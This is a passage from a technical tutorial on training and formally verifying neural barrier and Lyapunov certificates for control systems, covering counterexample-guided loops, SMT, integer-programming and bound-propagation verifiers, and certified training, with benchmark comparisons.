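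The tail made up 60% of the iterations, which seems a lot for a handful of repairs. Some of it is the waiting period before each verifier call. The remedy may also add to it, because the entering-state term keeps pushing the boundary outwards while the other losses push it back, and this could create some of the late counterexamples. The run without any remedy took only 3,500 iterations, though it ended with an empty set.

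### Does the loop have to end?

The ordinary loop of training and verification may never end. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, a 2020 paper on learning barrier functions this way, calls the loop sound, which means that any certificate it returns is valid, but not that it will ever return one. Chen and colleagues point out that an update isn't guaranteed to bring the network any closer to a valid certificate.

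They obtain a guarantee by giving up most of the network's freedom. First they train the whole network as usual. If verification fails, they freeze everything except the last linear layer, so that V is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also replace the invariance condition by a stronger one,

V(f(x)) ≤ γ V(x) at every state x in the domain,

with a fixed γ ≥ 0. Wherever V(x) ≤ 0, this makes V(f(x)) ≤ 0 as well. For any given state, the inequality is linear in the last-layer weights, so the weights that satisfy it form a half-space. The valid weights are those that lie in all of these half-spaces, and they form a convex set.

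The original condition doesn't have this property. One certificate may have V(x) = 1 and V(f(x)) = 3, and another may have V(x) = −3 and V(f(x)) = −1. Both satisfy the condition at x, but their average violates it, with V(x) = −1 and V(f(x)) = 1.

Convexity lets the loop, a *cutting-plane method*, keep track of all the last-layer weights that satisfy the conditions at every state tested so far. The loop proposes weights near the middle of this region so that, if the verifier returns a counterexample, the condition at that state rules out a large part of the region along with the proposal. A proposal near the edge might rule out only a small part. Fixing a new counterexample can't bring back an earlier one, because each new proposal must satisfy the conditions at all earlier counterexamples. If the region becomes empty, no last layer works with these features, and the rest of the network needs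 retraining.

The proof that this ends relies on the following assumptions:

- The features and γ stay fixed throughout.
- The valid weights contain a ball of some radius ε > 0, so a small change to the best weights leaves them valid.
- The verifier always returns either a proof or a real counterexample, and never runs out of time.

For a single certificate function with M features, the loop then finds valid weights within a number of iterations proportional to (M + 1)²/ε². With 32 features and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 11 million, and each iteration may need a verifier call. The bound shows that the loop ends but gives little indication of how soon. According to the abstract, the loop succeeds whenever a valid barrier function exists, but the theorem also requires the set of valid weights to contain the ball. If that set has no thickness, the region could keep shrinking around it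 without the loop ever proposing valid weights.

The stronger condition also demands far more than safety requires, because with γ between 0 and 1, every trajectory that stays in the domain must approach the claimed set, even if it starts outside that set. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by training several functions at once and limiting each function's value at the next step by a weighted sum of all their values at the present step. In one of their examples, two linear functions certify a system for which a single function would have to be at least quadratic. They also hold the weights in these sums fixed, and the bound grows with the square of the number of functions.

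If no last layer works, training starts again on the whole network, and for this outer loop there is no guarantee. Still, Chen and colleagues report that the extra step raised the success rate and reduced the running time on a double integrator and on a quadrotor with six state variables. Their conditions also rule out an empty set, because V must be at most zero on a given set of initial states. That is a simple protection against shrinkage for anyone who knows in advance which states the certificate has to cover. (Training on guaranteed bounds over whole regions, as in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, doesn't need a separate verification step at all.)

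### Signs of trouble

In one of the failures that Yang and colleagues list, the search keeps finding counterexamples and training never eliminates them. They suggest that the network may be forgetting earlier repairs or that the search may be inefficient. Re-testing the stored counterexamples helps to tell these causes apart. If states that training had already repaired fail again, the network is forgetting, and larger batches or more old data should help.

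If the old repairs hold but new failures keep appearing one step upstream of them, the set is shrinking backwards along the trajectories. The shrinkage is necessary if those trajectories end in a violation, which a simulation can show. New failures among states where a remedy has just lowered V suggest that the remedy's coefficient is too large. If none of this fits, the network may be too small. The cutting-plane method can partly test this, since an empty feasible region proves that no choice of last-layer weights satisfies the method's conditions with the current features.

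The other failure is an empty set, which is easy to mistake for success because the counterexamples run out early and the verifier finds no fault. We can catch it by tracking the share of simulated safe states with V(x) ≤ 0 during training and stopping when that share collapses, instead of waiting for the proof. If almost every simulation ends in a violation, the set is empty because the policy is unsafe, and the policy needs retraining.

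## Proving that no counterexample is left

When the search no longer finds counterexamples and the claimed set is still large enough to be useful, a verifier has to rule out counterexamples in all remaining states by checking whole regions at once. Satisfiability solvers divide the states into small boxes, and integer programming uses the linear pieces of the network. Bound propagation also uses boxes but computes much tighter bounds inside them.

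### Solvers for real arithmetic

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. We give it the negation of the certificate condition, so any solution is a counterexample. Solvers such as Z3 are exact but don't accept functions such as the cosine. Chang and colleagues used dReal in their training loop, which accepts these functions as long as every variable has finite bounds. dReal uses *interval arithmetic*, which computes with ranges instead of numbers and returns a range guaranteed to contain every possible result.

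These ranges can be far too wide. Suppose we want to prove that F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 is positive on [0, 1]. Its minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts x² between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 0, so it gives F a lower bound of −0.7. F could equal −0.7 only if x were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

Smaller cells give better bounds. On a cell that runs from a to a + w, the lower bound is a² − (a + w) + 0.3, which equals F(a) − w. The cell therefore passes only if it is narrower than F(a). A cell that starts at 0 can be almost 0.3 wide, while one that starts at 0.5 must be narrower than 0.05. If the solver halves every cell that fails, the proof goes as follows:

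| Cell width | Cells checked | Cells that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 10 | 7 |
| 1/32 | 6 | 6 |

The quarter from 0 to 0.25 passes as a single cell, and only the region from about 0.44 to 0.63 needs the narrowest cells. The finished proof has 15 cells, compared with 32 on a uniform grid of width 1/32. But the solver also checked 14 cells that failed, for a total of 29 checks, so splitting this way saves hardly any work with one variable.

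With more variables, using narrow cells only in the hard region greatly reduces the number of cells. The six narrowest cells cover 3/16 of the interval. If the hard region takes up this much of each axis, it needs 6^d narrow cells with d variables, compared with 32^d for the whole domain. With six variables, that is about 47,000 cells instead of a billion. With twelve, it is 2.2 billion instead of 10^18, so the hard region alone is still a problem. For forward invariance, the hard cells usually lie along the boundary of the claimed set, which has d − 1 dimensions, so halving their width multiplies their number by 32 with six variables and by 2,048 with twelve.

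If dReal discards every cell, it returns "unsat", and the condition holds. If it is left with a tiny cell that it can't discard, it returns "δ-sat", which means a solution exists once we loosen the inequalities by a small tolerance δ. For instance, if the minimum of F were 0.0005 and δ were 0.001, dReal could return "δ-sat" even though F is positive everywhere. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts this result as inconclusive. We can evaluate the condition at the state dReal returns, and if it fails there, we have a real counterexample. If it holds, we have no answer, just as after a timeout.

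Interval arithmetic handles neural networks poorly because it combines the ranges of a layer's units as if they were unrelated, even though they all depend on the same state. This makes the computed ranges too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) states that dReal can typically handle only systems with three state variables or small networks.

### Integer programming for ReLU networks

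A ReLU network is a linear function in any region where none of its units switches on or off. *Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) takes advantage of this. Let y be the input of a unit and z its output, and suppose we know that y lies between l and u for every state in the domain. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and z = y. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. Only when l < 0 < u is the unit undecided. The encoding then adds a binary variable s, with s = 1 for on and s = 0 for off, and four inequalities:

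z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y − l(1 − s), z ≤ u·s

Setting s = 1 forces z = y, and s = 0 forces z = 0. Together with the network's weighted sums, the limits of the domain and the requirements V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) ≥ 0, these inequalities describe all invariance counterexamples and the harmless boundary cases from earlier.

The solver first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks an s with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with s = 0 and one with s = 1. It discards a subproblem when its linear program has no solution and splits the others further. This method is branch-and-bound applied to on–off patterns instead of cells.

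If the solver discards every subproblem, the condition holds, apart from numerical errors. If it finds a solution in which every s is 0 or 1, that solution contains a state, and we can check whether the state is a counterexample. Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of these two results because there are finitely many patterns. If it times out, some subproblems are still open.

In the benchmark tasks with nonlinear dynamics, the invariance check by Yang and colleagues evaluates the value network at a state x, uses a dynamics network to find the next state, and evaluates the value network at that state. Each of these three steps involves 64 hidden units, so up to 192 units can be undecided, which allows about 6 × 10^57 on/off patterns. Most of these patterns can't occur, because the units all depend on the same few state variables. A single layer of 32 units divides the state space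 into at most 529 pieces with two state variables, 41,449 with four and about 1.1 million with six.

The encoding also requires every function in the problem to be piecewise linear. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate any nonlinear dynamics and constraints with small ReLU networks, then verify the certificate for this approximate system.

### Training networks with fewer pieces

Verification time depends on the number of linear pieces, so Yang and colleagues train their networks to have fewer. Their method, *activation pattern alignment*, adds a small random displacement to each training state and compares each hidden unit's input at the original and displaced states. If the input is positive at one state and negative at the other, a border between two linear pieces lies between the states. A penalty then pushes the product of the two inputs towards positive values, so that the unit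 is on at both states or off at both.

Yang and colleagues scale the penalty so that each switching unit counts as about 1, however large its inputs are. Units that don't switch add nothing to the penalty, so it doesn't restrict how they fit the value function. The method applies only during initial training, before the search for counterexamples begins.

The table compares it with no regularisation, *weight decay* (which penalises large weights) and a signal-to-noise loss (which is meant to make ReLU units more stable). The times are for the final proof, in seconds. "Over limit" means that fine-tuning passed two hours or, for the robot dog with the signal-to-noise loss, 100,000 iterations.

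| Task | State variables | No regularisation | Weight decay | Signal-to-noise loss | Pattern alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 393.3 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | over limit | 141.0 | over limit | 2.9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over limit | 133.2 | 1,009.1 | 171.5 |
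| Point mass | 4 | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | over limit | 48.2 |
| Robot dog | 5 | over limit | 1,043.9 | over limit | 311.9 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 178.3 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 | 5.5 |

Pattern alignment reduced the time for the unicycle from 43 minutes to 11.6 seconds. For the quadrotor, the final proof took 2.9 seconds, while the run without regularisation exceeded the two-hour limit without producing a verified certificate. These two quadrotor figures aren't directly comparable, because the limit applies to fine-tuning, including failed verifications, and not just to the final proof. Still, Yang and colleagues attribute the timeouts to slow verification.

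Weight decay, which most training software already includes, achieved much of the same speed-up. It was almost as fast as pattern alignment on the unicycle and faster on the double integrator, the pendulum and the cart-pole. Pattern alignment was 49 times as fast on the quadrotor and had a smaller advantage on lane keeping and the robot dog. It also gave dynamics networks with smaller errors, and larger verified sets. For the nonlinear tasks, each column uses its own dynamics networks, so the verification problems weren't exactly the same.

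Yang and colleagues estimated the number of linear pieces by counting the distinct on/off patterns of the units at a million random states, which misses some pieces. By this count, pattern alignment cut the number of pieces to about a fifth in the dynamics networks and about a quarter in the value networks, on average. Those averages don't explain why verification became 145 times faster on lane keeping, where the dynamics are linear and only the value network could become simpler. Either this network lost far more pieces than average, or the count isn't a very good predictor of verification time. Stronger regularisation removes more pieces, but the dynamics model becomes less accurate and the certificate recognises fewer safe states.

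Zhang and colleagues use a similar penalty for control barrier functions, but only near the boundary of the claimed set, because the continuous-time invariance condition only involves pieces that the boundary crosses. They group the boundary states into clusters and encourage similar on–off patterns within each cluster, because encouraging similar patterns along the whole boundary would restrict the network too much.

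The verifier by Zhang and colleagues lists the pieces that the boundary crosses. It finds the first one on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then works outwards from neighbour to neighbour. For each piece, it first tries a quick test that is sufficient for safety. If the test fails, it solves the exact nonlinear problem, which either proves the condition or returns a counterexample. It also checks the borders where pieces meet, since the slope changes there. Zhang and colleagues report that verification is significantly faster than with earlier exact methods and that the computation grows with the number of boundary pieces. A boundary in a space with more state variables can cross many more pieces, so the method delays the growth in computation with dimension but doesn't remove it.

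### Bound propagation

Bound propagation divides the domain into boxes, as dReal does, but passes linear bounds from one operation to the next instead of ranges. In the example, the curve x² lies above all of its tangents. The tangent at 0.5 is x − 0.25, so

F(x) ≥ (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05

The two x terms cancel, which gives the exact minimum for the whole interval without any splitting. The bound is exact because the tangent touches the curve where F is smallest. The tangent at 0.25 also gives a valid bound, but it only proves that F is at least −0.2625. The α,β-CROWN verifier therefore adjusts such choices by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

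For an undecided ReLU unit whose input lies between l and u, the output has these bounds:

α·y ≤ z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2, the linear upper bound on its output is 2/3 too high when the input is 0. Splitting the box of states narrows the input range and shrinks this gap, which disappears once the input doesn't change sign within a box.

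To bound the whole function, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound, it replaces each of these outputs by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a bound in terms of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step until only the state variables are left:

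F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box

The smallest value of the right-hand side is at a corner of the box and takes one line of arithmetic to find. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

If the smallest value is positive, the box contains no counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the box along either its longest side or the side with the largest product of slope and length. If one side has length 2 and slope 0.1, and another has length 0.5 and slope 3, the products are 0.2 and 1.5, so the second rule splits the shorter side. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, although it doesn't always help.

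The verifier accepts only boxes as domains, while the certificate condition concerns the claimed set, which can have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that it applies to every state in the box, requiring that either V(x) > 0 or V(f(x)) ≤ 0. A smaller box is settled when the bounds prove one of these inequalities for every state in it. Boxes far outside the claimed set are settled early because V is clearly positive there.

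"Verified" means the bounds proved that no box contains a counterexample. "Falsified" means the gradient search found a counterexample, either before splitting began or when the verifier searched again in one of the smaller boxes. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or steps. A failed bound test on a single box isn't evidence of a counterexample, because the bound may be too loose.

For a control barrier function in continuous time, the verifier also has to bound the slope of the network, since the rate of change of V is its slope times the system's velocity. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bound propagation to slopes, for ReLU and many other activation functions. They replace each product of two uncertain quantities with linear bounds. For example, if p and q both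 lie between 0 and 1, pq is at least 0 and at least p + q − 1. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and subdivide those where the bounds are inconclusive.

Vertovec and colleagues report that they can verify larger networks than the best SMT-based methods can. They name the number of state variables as a second bottleneck. The number of regions still grows with the number of state variables, even when bounding each region takes less compute.

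### Which verifier suits which certificate

Yang and colleagues chose basic integer programming because, they write, the more advanced methods perform even worse on small problems. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who write that integer programming and SMT solvers typically scale poorly. Neither team compared the two approaches on the same certificates. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on neural network robustness, and the tutorial by Li and colleagues gives no timings for integer programming.

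Both can be right, because they address different problems. The linear program uses all the inequalities for all the units at once, so it can rule out more in each branch than bound propagation, which keeps one lower and one upper line per unit. But each linear program takes longer to solve, and thousands of them are hard to run in parallel. Computing tight bounds on few branches makes sense with up to 192 hidden units and an eight-core processor, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. For larger networks and a graphics processor, it makes more sense to compute loose bounds on many boxes.

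In practice, users of each method also use the other. Yang and colleagues compute the limits l and u by bound propagation, and these limits determine how many binary variables they need. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description by the winning team, α,β-CROWN, which uses integer programming for smaller networks, with limits from its own bound propagation.

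Integer programming is a good first choice if the network is small and the dynamics are piecewise linear. If the dynamics contain a sine or a product of variables, bound propagation can handle the original equations, whereas integer programming would require approximating them first.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can return a false proof, for example because of rounding errors. Just below 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a verifier adds and subtracts terms close to 1,000 and gets a lower bound of 0.00001, we can't trust the sign of that bound. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, so bounds this close to zero are worth recomputing in 64-bit.

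Tolerances can change what the verifier proves. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues let it check that a Lyapunov function satisfies

W(f(x)) < 0.9·W(x) + 0.000001

The last term is needed because W can't strictly decrease at the rest point. It also allows W to rise wherever W is below 0.00001, so the proof shows that the system ends up in this tiny region, though not necessarily at the rest point. This is good enough for most purposes, but it is weaker than stability.

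In the method of Yang and colleagues, the solver's tolerance can produce false counterexamples and delay a valid proof. An optimiser such as Gurobi accepts solutions that violate an inequality very slightly, so V(f(x)) has to be below zero by some margin before the optimiser reports that no counterexample exists.

Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small amount. Two verifiers could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original problem and the other about the loosened one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but its counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. Some borderline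 cases remain open because the reference program that evaluates the network also rounds its results.

For certificates, the same rule means that a state returned by the verifier should lie exactly inside the domain, and that we should evaluate V(x) and V(f(x)) there with the software that will run the certificate.

Programming errors are more serious. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal them, because nobody knows whether a claimed proof is correct when no verifier has found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by planting 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The networks give wrong outputs at chosen inputs and correct, stable outputs at most others, so a gradient search is unlikely to find the counterexamples. The benchmark exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

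The α,β-CROWN team has since proposed a version for the annual competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that version has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. The competition also discourages false claims by awarding 10 points for a correct result and none for a timeout, and deducting 150 for an incorrect result.

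Certificate training produces similar test cases as a by-product. Each time the search finds a counterexample, we can save it with the network's current weights. If the verifier later reports a proof of the condition for those weights on a box containing that state, the verifier has a bug. The hardest counterexamples to find are the most useful, because the verifier's own gradient search would quickly find the easy ones, leaving its proof procedure untested.

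### How to read a timeout

LLM2Cert includes an example of a timeout on a problem with a short proof. The system asks a language model for a certificate written as a formula. It sends each condition either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or directly to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Lean also receives any conditions the solvers leave unresolved.

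The example has two state variables and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive on the safe side, so it has to increase on the unit circle. Its rate of change there is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

The solvers Z3 and Yices don't support the cosine, and dReal needs finite bounds, which this problem doesn't have. The only suitable solver, cvc5, timed out. Lean accepted a short proof. On the unit circle, the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1, the third is at least −0.7 and the fourth is never negative, so the sum is at least 0.3. The timeout therefore wasn't caused by a violation or a thin margin.

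Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems, 25 of which have five or more state variables, and verified certificates for 81. The SMT solvers alone left 22 of these 81 certificates unresolved. This comparison favours LLM2Cert because it includes only certificates that the full system had already verified. It still shows that a solver can time out on many valid certificates, at least with a limit of 30 seconds. The certificates were human-readable formulas, and a trained network with thousands of weights offers much less structure for such a proof.

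The time limit is often arbitrary. α,β-CROWN's standard limit for refining bounds is 360 seconds. Under that limit, the cart-pole certificate whose proof took 21 hours would have come back as "unknown", although it was valid.

We can learn more from the unsettled boxes than from the elapsed time. If their number is falling steadily, a longer run may finish the proof. If they lie along the boundary of the claimed set and their bounds approach zero as the boxes shrink, the condition probably holds with almost no margin, and retraining with a larger margin will help more than waiting. If the bounds in very small boxes stay clearly on the wrong side of zero, the condition is probably violated there, because the bounds become nearly exact as a box shrinks. Evaluating the condition at the centre of the box will usually confirm the violation. We can learn little from large boxes with poor bounds,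 since the verifier has hardly begun to split them.

Integer programming doesn't produce boxes, but we can have the solver maximise V(f(x)) instead of looking for any solution. The solver then keeps an upper bound on the worst violation, which falls as it discards subproblems. Yang and colleagues give the solver no objective, so they have no such bound after a timeout.

### Training on the boxes that remain

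The unsettled boxes also show where to train next. Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues that uses branch-and-bound to find the parts of the state space where a control barrier function isn't guaranteed to satisfy its conditions, then adds states from those parts to the training data. In the earlier example, the cells that still fail at a width of 1/16 run from about 0.44 to 0.63 and contain the minimum of F. If there were six variables and the hard region took up the same share of each axis, only about one in 23,000 uniform random samples would land in it.

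An unsettled box may not contain any counterexample, so a loss that is zero wherever the condition holds would often have no effect on samples from such boxes. The loss must also penalize points where the condition holds by less than a chosen margin. Raising the minimum of F from 0.05 to 0.1 would double the allowable cell width in the hardest region, which with six variables would reduce the number of cells there by a factor of up to 64. Since the bounds in α,β-CROWN are differentiable, training can also improve the bound on a box directly.

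## Training on whole regions and splitting the system into parts

*Certified training* uses a verifier's bounds as the loss, so it lowers a guaranteed upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states, where ordinary training lowers the violation only at single states. If the bound reaches zero, the box contains no counterexamples. The boxes have to cover the state space, so their number still grows quickly with the number of state variables. If a system consists of weakly connected parts, we can train a separate certificate for each part instead of covering the full state space.

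### The worst case over a box as the loss

Take the earlier measure of an invariance violation, g(x) = min{−V(x), V(f(x))}. For each box B, bound propagation gives a number ḡ(B) such that g(x) ≤ ḡ(B) at every state x in B. If the boxes B₁, …, Bₙ cover the domain, the loss is

loss = sum over all boxes of max{0, ḡ(Bᵢ) + ε}

for some small ε > 0. No term can be negative, so the loss is zero only if ḡ(Bᵢ) ≤ −ε for every box. Every state in the domain lies in at least one box, so g is negative everywhere and forward invariance holds throughout the domain. Zero loss is therefore a proof, apart from rounding errors . The margin ε is necessary because a state with V(x) = 0 and V(f(x)) > 0 is a counterexample even though g(x) = 0.

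The proof applies only to the weights at which we computed the loss, so training has to stop at those weights. A positive loss is inconclusive, like any failed bound test.

### What loose bounds cost

The function F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 from the previous section is positive on [0, 1], but interval arithmetic on the whole interval gives a lower bound of −0.7. Suppose that the constant is a trainable weight b instead of 0.3. F is positive if b is above 0.25. If we train on interval bounds, b has to rise further before they prove this:

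| Equal boxes | b must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.375 |
| 32 | 0.281 |

With one box, the bound rejects every valid b between 0.25 and 1, so training pushes b to 1, four times the value it needs. Training a certificate against a loose bound can similarly raise V at safe states and shrink the claimed set. Using more boxes or tighter bounds reduces this effect. The tangent bound in the earlier example was exact with a single box.

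*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for certificates of systems with random disturbances. If a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the boxes shrink, but a certificate without any margin may keep a positive loss however small the boxes are. The theorem assumes that a valid network is given, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

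### Splitting boxes during training

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use a verifier's selective splitting during training as well. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function W, which has to fall by a fixed fraction at each step. It works as follows:

1. Divide the domain into a uniform grid with roughly as many boxes as one training batch holds, which is 30,000.
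2. Train on the bounds. After each epoch, halve every box whose bound is still positive. To choose the side to cut, compute the loss of the two halves for each possible cut and take the cut with the lowest loss.
3. In each box, also search for the worst violation with ten steps of projected gradient descent, and add it to the loss with a small weight.
4. If too few random states lie in the claimed region, add a penalty that pulls more of them in, to prevent the shrinkage described earlier.
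5. Pass the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits them further until it has a complete proof.

(The formula that Shi and colleagues print for the penalty in step 4 has two signs reversed compared with their description of it.)

Training never reached zero loss in the experiments. When it ended, between 94.0% and 99.9993% of the boxes passed, and the verifier had to finish the proof for all nine systems. The failed boxes made up a smaller share of the domain than of the total number of boxes, at least where training had split them most often.

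Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with a 2024 CEGIS method by Lujie Yang and others (not the team behind Cersyve-9). The comparison is fair because three of the four researchers who developed CT-BaB also worked on that method, and both use the same network designs. The last two systems in the table are planar quadrotors, and the eight-variable one has to estimate its state from lidar readings.

| System | State variables | Training: CEGIS | Training: CT-BaB | Final proof: CEGIS | Final proof: CT-BaB | Certified volume: CEGIS | Certified volume: CT-BaB |
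|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.3 | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

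CT-BaB made the final proof between 11 and 80 times faster and certified a larger region on every system. Training took longer on the three larger systems. On the quadrotor with six variables, the extra training time outweighed the time saved on the proof, so CT-BaB took 1.51 hours in total compared with 1.24. On the one with eight variables, it took 2.8 hours in total compared with 9.0.

The largest improvement in volume, a factor of 164 with eight variables, makes the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The certified region covers 88% of the domain for the pendulum, but only 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1% for the eight-variable one. Geometry explains part of this drop, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it.

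Much of the speed-up on the largest system comes from reusing the training boxes. When the verifier started from the undivided domain instead, it hadn't finished after 12 hours. Even with reuse, it examined 2.7 billion boxes, compared with 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 12 for the pendulum.

For the cart-pole and both quadrotors, W is a quadratic function with a trainable matrix, not a neural network, and the controllers have only eight units in each hidden layer. The results with six and eight variables therefore show that certified training can produce verified neural controllers of that size, but they are weaker evidence about neural certificates. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation, and suggest splitting on the network's hidden units as well as on its inputs.

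They also trained a controller for a simplified vertical-take-off aircraft with six variables. The method of *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* had also produced one, but its training failed after a later team fixed an error in the implementation.

### Barrier certificates trained on sets

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* describes a method for continuous-time systems that trains until the loss is exactly zero, so it needs no final verifier. The loss has one term for each condition on the barrier function V: its sign on the unsafe set, its sign on the initial set, and its decrease wherever V = 0.

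The method passes whole sets of states through the network as *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, where the centre c and the vectors g are fixed and each β ranges from −1 to 1. Unlike separate intervals, zonotopes preserve information about which quantities vary together. Suppose two hidden units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Calculating with intervals gives only the range −2 to 2, whereas in a zonotope both outputs are represented by the same β, which cancels. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly onto another. At an activation function, the method computes a zonotope that contains all the true outputs but is slightly larger than the set they form.

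For the unsafe and initial sets, the loss compares the bounds on V with zero. The third condition is harder, because the set where V = 0 has an unknown shape that changes with every update. The method therefore encloses it anew each time:

1. Pass the state space through the network as a zonotope.
2. Keep only the values of β for which the output could be zero. For example, if the output is within 0.3 of 0.5 + 2β, it can be zero only for β between −0.4 and −0.1, which removes 85% of the range.
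3. Split what is left into smaller zonotopes and repeat.

On each remaining piece, the method bounds the rate of change of V along the dynamics. Passing sets backwards through the network gives a set containing every possible gradient of V on that piece, and interval arithmetic gives a set containing every possible velocity. The product of these two sets gives an upper bound on the rate. If this bound is negative on every piece, V decreases wherever V equals zero.

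The experiments compare this method with two CEGIS tools, FOSSIL and SynNBC, on 13 benchmarks. Each tool ran ten times from different random networks. The table shows average times and the success rate where it was below 100%. A dash means SynNBC couldn't handle the benchmark. The third column gives the number of hidden layers in the set-trained network.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
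|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | – |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 1 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | – |
| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) | – |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | – |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Ratschan | 3 | 0 | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | – |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s |
| Ratschan | 5 | 0 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | – |
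| Peruffo | 6 | 0 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 6.3 s |
| Ratschan | 7 | 0 | 0.6 s | 1.0 s | – |
| Peruffo | 8 | 0 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 25.6 s |
| Ratschan | 9 | 0 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 benchmarks. The paper calls FOSSIL consistently slower, but its figures show FOSSIL was faster on the other four. The difference in reliability is less certain, because if both tools were equally reliable on the six-variable benchmark, all three failures would still be FOSSIL's about one time in ten. The experimenters also chose the network and training settings separately for each benchmark, and picked networks that succeeded in all runs.

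The times hardly rise with the number of state variables, but these benchmarks don't test dimension very well. Every certificate for four or more variables has no hidden layer, so V is a linear function and the boundary of the claimed set is a flat plane. For the Ratschan benchmark, we can even write down a valid certificate by hand:

V(x) = −x₁ − 3.2x₂ − 0.945

V uses only the first two variables and works for all four versions. On the initial set, x₁ ≥ −0.3 and x₂ ≥ −0.2, so V is at most −0.005. On the unsafe set, x₁ ≤ −0.15 and x₂ ≤ −0.25, so V is at least 0.005. Throughout the state space, x₁ increases at a rate of at least 0.976, and x₂ rises or falls at a rate of at most 0.3. V therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.976 − 3.2 × 0.3 = 0.016. The seven extra variables in the largest version make almost no difference.

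Networks with hidden layers are much harder to train this way. On the four-variable Peruffo benchmark, a linear V always worked, but with one hidden layer of eight units, only 40% to 90% of the runs succeeded, depending on how finely the method enclosed the zero set. These runs took between 47 seconds and six minutes. With two hidden layers, the success rate was 50% at best.

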